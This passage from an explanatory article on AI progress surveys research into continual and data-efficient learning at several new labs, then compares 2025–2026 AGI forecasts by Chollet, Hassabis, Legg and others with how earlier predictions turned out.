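Mass copying makes inefficient learning affordable when the experience is plentiful and the skill is useful to many customers, but it doesn't replace quick learning from scarce or local experience. If doctors have recorded only 200 cases of a rare disease, copying the model won't produce more. A million copies working elsewhere won't learn how one supplier writes its invoices. Javed similarly argues that because the company Cursor updates one of its programming models from the behavior of thousands of users,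 a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with what everyone else is teaching it.

### Research on other routes

Several companies are looking for better learning methods. One of them, Oak Lab, follows a 12-step research plan that Sutton published in 2022. An early step is to let a network learn continually without forgetting. Each weight would have its own step size, which determines how much one new example can change that weight. The system would learn the step sizes as it learned everything else, and most would be tiny, to protect old knowledge. A related method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training determines which are useful. Sutton and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024. In their experiments, a standard network's accuracy on successive image tasks fell from 89% to 77% by the 2,000th task, and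 adding fresh units prevented this loss of learning ability.

Adjusting step sizes can't fully prevent catastrophic forgetting, though Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". In the café network example, new orders raised the coffee price and the cake weight needed to fall, so protecting that weight would have kept it at the wrong value. Javed also thinks that to use these methods, developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because a model has to learn the step sizes along with everything else. Oak Lab's long-term goal is to build a model with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with present technology but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

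Ilya Sutskever believes there is a principle that would let machines generalize as people do, but he declined to describe it in a November 2025 interview. He wants his company, Safe Superintelligence, to build something like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would know little at first but could learn any job after its release. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that little was known about the company beyond the $3 billion it had raised. Sutskever says the money is enough for research because the company doesn't have to serve customers. Patel, who interviewed him, countered with public estimates that OpenAI and similar companies spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

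Chollet founded the company Ndea with Mike Knoop in 2025. The Decoder describes Chollet's preferred approach as combining deep learning, for quick pattern recognition, with symbolic reasoning, for structured problem solving. The network would guide a program search. With 100 possible operations, there are ten billion chains of five. If the network could narrow the choice to five promising operations at each step, only 3,125 chains would remain. The best offline ARC systems of 2026 do something similar, since a language model proposes programs and exact tests reject the bad ones. They are the most encouraging evidence for Ndea's approach, although they depend on large pretrained models.

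LeCun's company, AMI Labs, works on world models that predict an abstract description of what comes next, instead of every word or pixel. Korchinski and colleagues' proof gives this idea some theoretical support, because in their artificial language, predicting hidden representations needed far less data than predicting tokens. LeCun's former group at Meta published a practical example, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple arm movements in laboratories that were not in its training data. It needed very little robot data, but the video it trained on lasts more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

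Two other companies are taking different approaches. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, wants systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. AlphaZero is the best precedent, although the rules of a board game make it unusually easy to simulate practice games and score them exactly. Flapping Airplanes, which started in 2026, aims to train models on far less data, so its goal is closest to BabyLM's. The leading results on ARC-AGI-3, freelance projects and open conjectures have so far all come from systems built around language models.

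### Surveys and forecasts

A March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is often cited against scaling. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of its 475 respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. However, OpenAI had announced o3 only three months earlier, and some respondents may not have counted reasoning models as a current approach. The survey also predates the much stronger models of 2026, so it doesn't show how researchers have judged them.

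Voss's headline refers to Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who by Voss's account moved his median estimate for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article appeared in October 2026, but Kokotajlo made the change that January, eight months before Astra.

Later statements were more optimistic. In March, Chollet's estimate was around 2030. After Astra's release, according to Pixel Magazine, he said progress was "twice as fast" as he had expected and brought his forecast forward. The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's view in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), and Digg reported Legg's in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that AGI is already here, and notes that neither defined it.

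| Date in 2026 | Who | Estimate | Meaning of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Chollet | Around 2030, later shortened | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do |
| September | Brockman | "I do think we're there" | Not specified |
| September | Huang | Already here | Not specified |
| October | Hassabis | Within two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the most gifted |
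| November | Legg | 65% chance before 2028 | The cognitive things people can typically do |

These people are forecasting different events. Legg could be right about 2028 even if AI still fell short of Hassabis's much higher standard. Brockman, Huang, Hassabis and Legg also work for companies that benefit from high expectations. That doesn't explain why Chollet, who has spent years criticizing the industry's approach, moved in the same direction.

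By September 4, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so it is a poor sample of what forecasters in general believed.

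The writer Benjamin Todd reached a different conclusion in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July.

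The two records are consistent if AI has improved faster than most people expected but more slowly than its boldest promoters claimed. Todd's results give good reason to distrust cautious forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue. They are less useful for judging whether machines will learn from as little data as people do, since a company can raise both scores and revenue by training on more data. On learning from limited data, the BabyLM organizers' early prediction of human-level results within a few years has not yet come true.
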